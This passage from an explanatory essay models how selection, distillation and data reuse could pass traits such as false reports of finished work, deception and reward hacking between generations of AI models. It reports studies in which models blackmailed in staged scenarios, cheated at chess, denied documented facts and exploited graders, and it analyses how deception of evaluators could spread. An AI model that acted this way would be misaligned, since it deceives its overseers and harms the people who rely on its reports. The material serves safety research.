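Gui and colleagues looked for harmful selection in public data with known correct answers. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as answers overall. The six exceptions were all in code generation.

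With three of those reward models, choosing the top-scoring program was worse than choosing at random. The share of chosen programs that were correct fell by 8 to 17 percentage points as the number to choose from rose from 1 to 32. With a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, results were best when choosing between two programs and 6 points lower when choosing among 32.

Overoptimisation is therefore far from universal at these numbers, but it did occur in the kind of work that automated AI development relies on most. Companies can often grade code by running it, which avoids some of a reward model's errors but allows others, such as accepting programs written to pass the particular tests. A grader's ordinary accuracy predicted overoptimisation almost as well as a measure designed for the top scores, so routine accuracy checks are useful.

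Combining several graders can help because a candidate that exploits one may fail with another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Graders that miss the same flaw will still choose the wrong winner.

### Selection measured in bits

Selection can also be measured in bits, so it can be compared with the amount of information in a program or a model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here describes how much the choices of a laboratory that picks the top scorer differ statistically from those of a laboratory that picks at random from the same candidates.

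To calculate it, rank all possible candidates by score from 0 to 1. A lottery winner's rank u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of n has a rank with density nu^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, or ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Because ln u averages −1/n, the result is:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

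| Candidates | Bits in one round, at most | Bits in ten rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 118 |

Many researchers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers, each half the time. Selection can at most determine which answer comes out, which is one bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when no two candidates are likely to be the same, as with separately trained models.

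Best-of-n selection achieves nearly the largest gain possible for the amount of selection it applies. Aouad and colleagues show that K nats of selection can raise the average of a normally distributed quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For 100 candidates, that maximum is 2.69 standard deviations, and picking the top scorer achieves 2.51.

Biologists have looked for a similar limit on evolution. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) quotes the physicist David MacKay, who credits the geneticist Motoo Kimura with a limit of one bit per generation. That limit assumes the population can double in one generation. Selection then keeps one individual in two, and a choice between two equal possibilities is worth one bit. A laboratory that keeps one candidate in 1,000 can exceed this limit because it discards a larger share of its candidates.

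Worden's own estimate in 1995 was about one bit per generation, with or without sexual reproduction. But in MacKay's model, recombination during sexual reproduction lets a population gain up to roughly the square root of its genome size, in bits, per generation. Worden replies that it is "absurd" to assume, as MacKay does, that fitness in any living species is a simple sum over genes. The disagreement is somewhat relevant to AI models that developers make by merging several parents, but most recorded lineages have one parent per model.

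The amount of information also depends on how information is defined. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that under Kimura's method, the spread of a single variant can count for any number of bits if the variant starts out rare enough. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they measure how strongly a laboratory selects, not how much useful information the winner contains.

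With 85 bits, selection can pick out one possibility among 2^85, or about 4 × 10^25. That would be enough to settle 85 independent yes-or-no choices in a training recipe if the score had no noise and were sensitive to each choice.

Eighty-five bits are far too few to build a model. They would encode fewer than 11 characters of plain text. The weights of a small model with half a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 8 billion bits, more than 90 million times as many. Nearly everything such a model can do has to come from its training data and its developers' code.

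For the same reason, ten rounds of selection could not build an elaborate strategy for deceiving developers from nothing. But they wouldn't need to if training had already produced one in some candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 has such a strategy, singling out that type takes only about 10 bits of selection. Smaller changes need far less. The 0.25 standard deviation shift in the running example requires at least 0.045 bits, less than 1% of what a laboratory can apply by choosing the best of 100.

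## How much of a trait passes to the next system

In the running example, the winner reports unfinished work as finished 0.25 standard deviations more often than the average candidate. How much of that excess the next generation inherits depends on what the laboratory carries over. A successor that starts from the winner's weights begins with all of it, while one that shares only the winner's training code may begin with none.

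| What the laboratory carries over | What the successor keeps | What a fresh pretraining run erases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with continued training | Whatever the new training doesn't overwrite | Everything |
| A teacher model's answers (distillation) | Habits visible in the answers, and some that aren't | Most of the hidden part, if the new base model is unrelated to the teacher |
| Text by earlier models in the training data | Common habits; rare ones may drop out | Nothing, if the developers reuse the text |
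| Graders and training environments | The incentives that produced a trait | Nothing, though the trait has to develop again |
| Code and recipes | An exact copy | Nothing, though learned behaviour has to develop again |
| An AI researcher's design choices | Its preferences about data, teachers and settings | Nothing, if the same system designs the new run |

### Continued training

When training continues from a parent's weights, the successor starts as an exact copy. In the unmerged lines of Gilestro's six-generation experiment, each child took over its parent's adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a fixed model, and learned one new skill. Accuracy on the first skill was 85% at the start and 88% at the end.

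Each child was trained on 150 examples of old skills alongside 300 of the new one, so the experiment shows how well a skill lasts when developers try to keep it. An unwanted quirk would get no such training, but it may last anyway if nothing in the new training works against it.

A fresh pretraining run starts from random weights, so a quirk can return only through another channel.

### Subliminal learning

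Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Scientific American notes that the work has since appeared in Nature. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love owls.
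2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A program deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A student, which is a fresh copy of the same base model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction.
5. The experimenters ask the student about its favourite animal.

A student model trained on the output of a teacher that prefers owls often names owls as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If teacher and student started from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, whatever the output is about. In their experiments, the preference did not pass between unrelated models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

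Later work disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's capacity. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

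*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the peak at middling ranks to using one learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest rank gave the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly, so the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. But the same data can pass on most of a trait or almost none, depending on the training settings.

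The finding that traits pass only between related models has held up only partly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models whose initial weights and training data could be varied separately. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than every control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain among them was 0.8 points. Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurs but is usually weak. The strongest cases often followed long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

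The limit is much weaker when students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs with this method. The teacher can assign probability to the word "bear" itself, so the signal is less hidden than in lists of numbers. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from a smaller model to a larger one.

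*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the limit. It proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that produces the trait when added artificially. Part of this direction is specific to one model, so it helps less in predicting another model's output. Steering couldn't produce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and these preferences didn't pass to students either.

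More consequential traits than a liking for owls can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% without the training. In both experiments, the teacher and student shared a base model.

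### Ten generations of hidden inheritance

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the owl experiment to ten generations. Each new model was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on number lists from the previous model. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

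The lines kept 55.6% of the owl-mention rate in the first step and about 90% per generation after that. If every generation had kept only 55.6% of its parent's rate, the tenth would have mentioned owls in 0.3% of answers. An estimate from one generation can therefore badly understate how long a trait lasts.

These were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lines because their teachers produced many usable number lists. In another line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its answers, and the trait did not pass to the next system.

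Whether the trait showed also depended on the prompt. When the experimenters removed the model's default standing instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the original teachers. Nief and colleagues saw a similar effect in a student that mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the instruction used in training and 13% with no instruction. A laboratory that tests a successor under only one prompt can miss an inherited trait.

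### Habits that survive filtering

Most distillation uses ordinary answers, which can carry a trait between models that started from different weights. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes tests of this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the student picked up its habits of doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a staged scenario. The student didn't pick up these habits when the answers came from two models outside the Gemini family. Ordinary subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student had started from different weights.

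Removing the roughly 7% of prompts where either model's answer involved a date barely changed the student's confusion about the year. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with the other models' answers removed the confusion. Role-play prompts and blackmail followed the same pattern. Deletion may have had little effect because milder signs of the habit remain in the remaining answers, and the student infers the habit from those.

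Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found the same pattern with openly available models. Training on answers from a Gemma model that almost always blackmailed raised a Nemotron model's blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing their answers with another model's reduced it to 8.7%. Training a Qwen base model on the same Gemma model's answers, however, produced almost no blackmail.

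In another test, the teacher denied documented facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The student then denied 35% of these facts, up from 1%, although only four of the 20,000 training examples touched on these subjects. Adding 660 honest answers about them reduced the rate to about 5%. In the laboratory's case, deleting transcripts with false reports may therefore help less than adding honest reports on similar tasks.

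### Drift in model-written data

A model trained on text written by earlier models learns what those models tend to write, except for anything that happens to be missing from the text. Gilestro treats a model's knowledge as a collection of items (facts, abilities or habits), each of which appears in the model's output with some frequency. A child model trains on n samples of its parent's output and takes on the item frequencies in those samples. It loses any item that doesn't appear in them.

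This is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift in biology, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. The "individuals" here are training samples, so n is the size of a training set, not the number of models.

A model's diversity can be measured as the chance that two random picks from its output show different items. With n samples per generation, this diversity shrinks on average by the fraction 1/n each generation, as does the diversity of candidates in a population of effective size n. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations.

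Now add m verified samples of real data to each generation's training set, where m is much smaller than n. Drift removes H/n of diversity per generation. About 2m/n of all pairs now include a real sample, and such a pair differs with probability H*, the diversity of the real data. This adds about (2m/n)(H* − H). Diversity stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

H/n = (2m/n)(H* − H), so H = H* × 2m/(2m + 1)

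The size of the training set, n, cancels because a larger set slows drift and dilutes the real data by the same factor. The diversity preserved therefore depends on the number of real samples per generation, not their share of the set. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the real data's diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whether they are mixed with 200 model-written samples or 200 million.

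Ten samples can be enough for H because it mostly reflects common items. But an item that makes up one in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 of them. Real data also protect only the subjects they cover. In a simulation with ten subjects, using all the real data on one subject preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

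Trained networks also depart from pure drift, in a direction that depends on the kind of network. Gilestro's sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. It started with 30 kinds of handwritten digit and, without real data, produced only one after 15 generations. A real-data share of about 10% preserved all 30 kinds, compared with roughly 5% to keep 95% of diversity in the idealised model. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable bias to the copying step. Unlike drift, this bias acts in the same direction in every generation.

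Real data also pull the frequency of an unwanted quirk back towards its frequency in the source, which helps only if the source is free of the quirk.

### What 250 documents can do

In data poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports pretraining experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents did similar damage at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

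Gilestro regards drift and poisoning as examples of the same rule, that the number of copies reaching the model determines whether it acquires or keeps a rare behaviour. The comparison is reasonable, but neither result follows from the other. The drift formula describes what survives many rounds of resampling, while the poisoning experiments measured what a model learns in a single training run from documents designed to influence it.

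Even so, the finding suggests that a filter can remove nearly all the transcripts containing false reports and still leave enough to affect the next model. If a million transcripts of earlier models' work contain false reports and a filter catches 99.9% of them, 1,000 remain, four times the 250 documents used in the poisoning experiments. Ordinary transcripts probably have less effect than planted ones, but the laboratory should track how many remain as well as the percentage it removed.

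### Graders, recipes and AI researchers

Training the next system with the same grader preserves the grader's incentives. If the grader still gives credit for confident reports, even a model trained from random weights can learn to make confident but false ones, as the earlier model did.

Reusing a grader to train the next system is inheritance in the everyday sense, but it doesn't add to heritability if all 100 candidates trained with the same grader. The grader then shifts the trait in the same way in every successor, whichever candidate won, and this shift belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. A grader contributes to heritability only if the candidates trained with different graders and the winner's grader is used in the next round.

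Prompts are copied word for word, so a habit that comes entirely from an agent's prompt should have a heritability near 1 as long as the underlying model stays the same. A training recipe is also copied exactly, but its effect on behaviour has to develop again in each run and may differ with new data or another random seed.

An AI researcher can shape a successor without contributing any weights or text to it. For example, it might pick itself as the teacher, or reject training examples that conflict with its own habits. Technical settings can matter too. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the choice between a small add-on and full training made the difference between 87% and 3%, and a researcher could easily make that choice based on cost alone.

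It is hard to guess how much of a trait passes through this channel. A direct test would be to give the same research task to two AI systems that differ in one trait, have each train a successor from the same unrelated base model, and compare the successors on that trait.

### Estimating heritability from parents and successors

To estimate heritability, the laboratory would have to train successors from many of its candidates, including some that it would normally drop. It would then calculate the slope h² from the rates of false reports in parents and successors:

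h² = Cov(parent, successor) / Var(parent)

If parents with a rate of 14% have successors that average 12%, and parents with a rate of 6% have successors that average 8%, the slope is 4/8, or 0.5.

Estimating the slope precisely requires many models. With 20 parent-successor pairs, an estimated slope of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.9. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.09. Short tests also make the estimated slope too shallow. If true rates vary by 5 percentage points around 10% and the laboratory tests each parent on only 100 tasks, a true slope of 0.5 will look like 0.37.

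Shared developers and data are a more serious problem because they can create a slope even when nothing passes from parent to successor. Suppose two companies' models average 6% and 14% false reports because their graders differ, and the candidates within each company have a standard deviation of 3 points. If every successor returns to its company's average, heritability within each company is zero, but pooling the two companies would still give a slope of 0.64.

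Biologists separate ancestry from upbringing by having foster parents raise some of the young. AI researchers can do the equivalent by changing one ingredient and holding the others fixed, as Google DeepMind did when it changed the teacher but kept the same base model and prompts. Students' scores for date confusion and blackmail tended to follow their teachers', but a handful of teachers is too few to estimate reliably how much a student's score changes with its teacher's. The students also blackmailed more often than their teachers did, which simple copying would not explain.

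Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees that contain far more pairs but no measurements of behaviour. An AI company could run the full regression on its own models, and may have done so privately.

The distillation experiments allow a rougher estimate, which is the student's gain divided by the teacher's lead over the untrained student:

| Trait | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share passed on | Experiment |
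|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% | 0.48 | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 100% | 58.3% | 0.53 | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Mentioning owls, first generation | 0% | 100% | 55.6% | 0.56 | Vo and colleagues |
| Blackmail | 4.7% | about 100% | 25.8% | 0.22 | Conmy |
| Denying facts | about 1% | about 44% | about 35% | 0.79 | Conmy |

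Each share is the slope of a line through two points, the untrained model and a teacher with a strong form of the trait. A candidate that differs only slightly from its rivals might pass on a different share. The table also leaves out failures such as Conmy's Qwen student, whose share was close to zero. A reasonable middle value for heritability is therefore 0.5 when successors learn from a parent's output. Heritability should be nearer to 1 when they start from the parent's weights, and could be near zero when they inherit only a recipe that all the candidates shared.

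### The response in the running example

With h² = 0.5, the selection differential of 0.25 standard deviations gives a response of 0.125 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.6 percentage points with the spread assumed earlier.

Whether these steps add up depends on what the successor starts from. In the breeder's equation, successors lose part of their parent's lead over the other candidates but keep whatever the whole population had already gained. That suits a line of models that continues from its parents' weights. If each generation restarts from the same base model and learns only from its parent's output, it also loses part of the gains from earlier rounds. The table assumes the same selection differential in each round and no correction by the developers:

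| Heritability, h² | Response in the first round | After ten rounds, earlier gains kept | After ten rounds, restarting from the same base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 2.25 | 1.47 |

At a heritability of 0.5, ten rounds add about 6 percentage points of false reports if the line keeps its earlier gains. With restarts, ten rounds add little more than 1 point, and further rounds add almost nothing. Restarting gives much less protection if successors keep 90% of the trait, as the owl lines did after their first generation.

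## How deliberate design changes the speed and direction of selection

Selection acts on differences among candidates. In AI development, an engineer or an AI agent usually introduces those differences deliberately, for instance after reading the records of a failed run and guessing what went wrong. A redesign can be much larger than a mutation, as Boudry and Friederich noted, and a competent designer's changes help more often than random ones would. Changes that help stay in the code or the weights, so the next generation starts with them.

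### Directed variation

Cultural evolution researchers use the term "guided variation" for one form of directed change, in which individuals alter a trait in the same direction, for example by trial and error, and others copy them at random. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) point out in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* that selection is stronger when the variants differ more, while guided variation works even if they are all alike.

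Suppose each of the invented laboratory's 100 candidates makes false reports exactly 10% of the time. Choosing among them can't lower the rate, but retraining that halves each candidate's rate lowers the average to 5% in one round. This retraining would also halve the average if the candidates' rates differed.

Directed changes are not always improvements. *Culture without copying or selection* uses the term "convergent transformation" for changes that tend towards particular forms, whether or not those forms work better. An AI agent that tends to write long prompts may lengthen every prompt it edits, even if short ones work equally well.

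Such a tendency also affects which variants are available for selection. *Constructive neutral evolution* divides evolution into two steps, introducing variants and sorting them, and argues that a bias in the first step can steer the outcome even when selection does all the sorting. The strength of this effect depends on how many new variants arise. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* reports simulations of protein evolution by Cano and colleagues, who measured the supply of variants as population size times mutation rate. When this product was about 0.0001, the kinds of mutation that arose more often were proportionally more common among the changes that spread. Most of that influence disappeared as the product rose from 0.01 to 1.

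When good variants are rare, the first one to appear often wins, so the result depends heavily on which kind tends to appear. A laboratory that compares three designs from one AI agent will therefore mostly get what that agent tends to propose. Comparing thousands of designs gives selection more influence, because a better variant can then beat a more common one, but only if the proposals don't all share the same bias.

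A strong bias towards one kind of change can also exhaust the useful changes of that kind. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes experiments in which Deepa Agashe and colleagues altered the DNA-copying machinery of *E. coli* bacteria so that different kinds of mutation became common. Strains biased towards normally rare kinds had access to a broader set of beneficial mutations. In strains that exaggerated the normal bias, beneficial mutations were up to about ten times rarer. If AI agents behave similarly, a laboratory that has used one agent's ideas for many rounds might gain more from a different agent's proposals than from more proposals by the same one.

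### Three kinds of evolution compared

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses one model to compare the speed of selection with the speed of directed change. Each individual chooses action a or action b. Only one action pays off in each generation, the same one for everybody. Individuals that chose it leave m offspring, and the others leave none. Action a pays off with probability p. A lineage's behaviour f is the share of its members that choose a.

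The lineage grows by a factor of mf when a pays off and m(1 − f) when b does. Its average logarithmic growth is therefore:

p ln(mf) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − f))

A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, meaning it divides its members between the two actions in proportion to how often each pays off. If a pays off 99% of the time and every member chooses a, the lineage still dies out the first time b pays off.

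Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by dividing them differently:

R_p(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's, the same kind of quantity used earlier to measure selection in bits. Near the optimum, doubling the error in the lineage's probabilities roughly quadruples the regret.

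Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment changes. Action a used to pay off 40% of the time and now pays off 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses a with a probability of 60%, and all the others still choose it with a probability of 40%. Their regret is 0.081, which means that they grow about 8% more slowly per generation than they could. The population can adapt in three ways:

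- **Darwinian evolution.** Both lineages keep their behaviour, and only their shares of the population change.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** The maladapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the optimum, and its offspring inherit the improvement. The name comes from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives.
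- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before it learns, the maladapted lineage also generates one or more variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from 0 to 50%, and an evaluator keeps the best one.

The table gives the average number of generations until the population's regret falls to a given share of its starting value, from 200,000 simulated histories:

| Mechanism | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
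|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The Darwinian figure of 145 generations can be reconstructed from the ratio of the two types. When a is rewarded, the favoured type leaves 1.5 times as many offspring per head as the other type (60% against 40%). When b is rewarded, the other type has the same advantage. The ratio rises by a factor of 1.5 in 60% of generations and falls by the same factor in 40%, for a net gain of one factor of 1.5 every five generations. Going from one in 10,000 to the required share of about 90% takes 29 of these net gains, or 145 generations.

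The same calculation gives about 40 generations if half the population already has the favoured behaviour, and about 200 if only one individual in a million has it. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If no individual starts with the behaviour, Darwinian evolution never produces it, because the model has no mutation.

Learning has no such delay, because the maladapted majority itself moves towards the optimum. It closes 10% of its remaining gap each generation, which lowers its regret by about 19%, so after 22 generations the regret is below 1% of its starting value. Over that time the favoured type typically grows only from 0.01% to about 0.015% of the population, because learning removes its advantage before it can spread. Selection between the two types therefore contributes little, so the favoured type's rarity hardly matters.

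The agent-directed figure of 6.2 generations comes from the version with one variant, so the evaluator has nothing to choose between. The improvement from 22 to 6.2 generations therefore comes entirely from more directed change, an extra step that closes 25% of the gap on average. A Lamarckian lineage that closed 34% of its gap per generation would adapt at the same long-run rate. Choosing among variants has a smaller effect. Ten variants reduce the time from 6.2 to 3.9 generations, and twenty reduce it to about 3.7.

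If each variant takes 5% of the resources of a generation of learning, and learning closes 10% of the gap, adapting takes the fewest resources with five variants per generation. If learning closes 60% of the gap, that number falls to two. In this model, a system that learns well has less reason to use selection.

These results assume that learning and search always move in the right direction, but real redesigns sometimes make a system worse. Learning can also be slower than selection. If it closes 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations. With these numbers, Lo and Zhao's ranking of long-run speeds holds only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation.

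The figure of 145 also doesn't estimate how fast a laboratory can select. In the model, the favoured behaviour succeeds only slightly more often than the alternative, and nobody picks out the individuals that have it. A laboratory with a perfect test could make a favoured candidate the only parent in one round, if there was one to find. Rarity would still cause a delay, but a larger population can shorten it. If one candidate in 10,000 is of the favoured type, a laboratory that creates 100 new candidates per round would need about 100 rounds to find one. With 10,000 per round, it would usually need one or two.

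The optimum doesn't carry over to ordinary benchmarks either. If option a is right on 60% of a benchmark's tasks and the candidates can't tell which, always choosing a scores 60%, while choosing it 60% of the time scores 52%. Dividing the choices helps only when a single outcome determines whether the whole lineage survives.

### Faster progress towards the wrong target

In the comparison above, the evaluator knows the right behaviour. In Lo and Zhao's last theorem, the evaluator has a wrong target, and both search and learning move the agent toward it. The agent approaches this target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one. Adding more variants gets the agent there sooner but does not reduce the error in the target.

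Suppose the evaluator's target is 70% when the true optimum is 60%. An agent that starts at 40% passes the true optimum after about three generations with one variant per generation, or after one or two with ten variants. Its true regret falls almost to zero, then rises to 0.023, about 28% of its starting value. By the evaluator's measure, the agent improves throughout. The curve looks like the reward overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, although the cause here is a constant error in the target rather than errors that grow among the top scores.

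In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the evaluator's error. The original favoured type still chooses a with a probability of 60%, so it grows slightly faster than the lineage that the evaluator steered to the wrong probability, and it takes over. But if it starts at one in 10,000, it needs about 400 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator's target were 65%, which is closer to the truth, this would take about 1,700 generations, because a smaller error gives the favoured type a smaller advantage.

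An AI developer can't count on this repair. It works only if someone has kept the favoured type alive, and a laboratory that uses one parent per round discards that type at the start. It also requires a second source of selection that rewards what the developers really want. Customers might provide one for some faults, but a company that notices a fault can correct the evaluator directly, which is much quicker than waiting for a rival lineage to grow.

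### Harris's tree of programs

Lo and Zhao's agent moves along a single line towards a target. Harris drops the target and lets a program design successors that share almost nothing with it. The possible programs form an infinite tree, where each branch leads from a program to one that it might design. Harris treats returning to an earlier design as practically impossible because there are so many possible programs.

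Each program m proposes successor n with probability Q_nm, which people can't control because it follows from how the program runs. They do control the program's fitness, f, which is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. They might base fitness on how well the program does its tasks or on their own impression of it.

A program with high fitness can still have a poor future. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the first lineage is three times as large as the second. After four generations, the second is larger, by 8 to 3. The lineage exponent describes this long-run growth:

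g = lim Z(t)^(1/t)

Z(t) is the size of the lineage after t generations. The exponent is therefore the long-run geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. In the example, the exponent is 1 for the first program and 2 for the second, and the lineage with the higher exponent takes over.

A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. If every program has an exponent, evolution in this model gradually eliminates each branch whose exponent is lower than the first program's.

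Deliberate design doesn't guarantee that average fitness rises. Ronald Fisher proved that selection without mutation can't lower average fitness. This follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself and nothing changes between parent and offspring. But a redesign is a large change between parent and offspring, and it can lower fitness by more than selection raises it. In the simplest case, each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can fall to zero.

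A capable AI system can design a worse one. Harris points out that a temporarily worse design may be a necessary step towards a better one. A program can also be good at the tasks that determine its fitness but bad at designing programs.

### Locked copies

Harris shows that fitness rises to its maximum under a condition called η-locking (η is the Greek letter eta). Each program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. If η is 5%, at least one proposal in 20 is a locked copy, on average.

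With such backups, if the fitness of reachable programs has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. For any level below that maximum, however close, some program will eventually exceed it and leave a locked line, which then grows by more than that level in every generation. The rest of the population grows more slowly, partly because unlocked programs above the level keep losing offspring to locked lines. The locked lines above the level therefore take over.

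A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires that a fraction η of each program's successors be at least as fit as the program itself. Those successors need not be copies, and their own descendants can be worse. This guarantees that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η times the maximum, but average fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely.

A laboratory can come close to locking by entering its best earlier model in every new comparison. But a locked copy must also keep the same fitness in every later generation. If developers repair a flawed grader, an old model that exploited the flaw loses fitness, and Harris's condition no longer holds. The convergence result therefore applies only if developers never change what they reward.

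High fitness also doesn't ensure a good outcome. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected result may be terrible even as almost every program approaches maximum fitness. When fitness has no upper limit, low-fitness programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population.

### Capability and deception

Harris also applies the convergence result to programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that a program can have any combination of the two and that each evolves independently. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, selection then drives both to their highest reachable values.

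If capability and deception don't restrict each other, their sum is highest when capability is greatest and deception is most effective. A population whose average fitness approaches that highest sum must therefore approach the maximum of both. The result holds even if deception adds very little to fitness, because the proof allows unlimited time.

Selection does not maximise both capability and deception if the two compete for training effort. Suppose a fixed amount of effort can go into either capability, where each unit adds 3 to fitness, or deception, where each unit adds 1. Fitness is then highest when all the effort goes into capability. If each unit of deception added 4 instead, fitness would be highest when all the effort went into deception.

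*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses Lo and Zhao's growth model to study agents that must choose between finishing a task and keeping a rule of conduct. In an environment that rewards only finished tasks, the fastest-growing lineage always finishes them. If the environment sometimes rewards only rule-keeping, a lineage that always finishes tasks dies out the first time this happens. The fastest-growing lineage in that environment does each as often as the environment rewards it.

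Their agent can also learn from experience which choice to make. If 80 of its 100 lessons so far rewarded keeping the rule, then, ignoring any initial leaning, it would take 60 more lessons that reward only finished tasks before the agent broke the rule half the time. After 1,000 lessons in the same proportions, it would take 600. The violation rate rises well before that point, and in the first case 30 such lessons raise it from 20% to about 38%. Brennan and colleagues find that an agent that forgets old lessons is easier to shift towards breaking the rule.

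In this setting, design and experience can make good conduct last longer, but continued selection on task performance alone still gradually removes it. Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment can instil bad conduct just as effectively.

Harris concludes from his result that rewarding automatic, objective measures instead of human judgement could remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, though he accepts that systems could still exploit the measures. In the invented laboratory, false reports spread because an automatic grader gave credit for them, so replacing people with that grader would not have helped. An objective measure is useful to the extent that it tests whether the work is finished instead of relying on a report about it.

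### What the models can tell about ten or fifty generations

Harris's results describe what happens eventually. They don't give a rate, but the growth rule in his model does. Suppose that 1% of a very large population deceives its evaluators, that deception multiplies fitness by a fixed factor, and that all successors inherit it:

| Advantage from deception | Share after 10 generations | Share after 50 generations | Generations until half the population has it |
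|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 462 |
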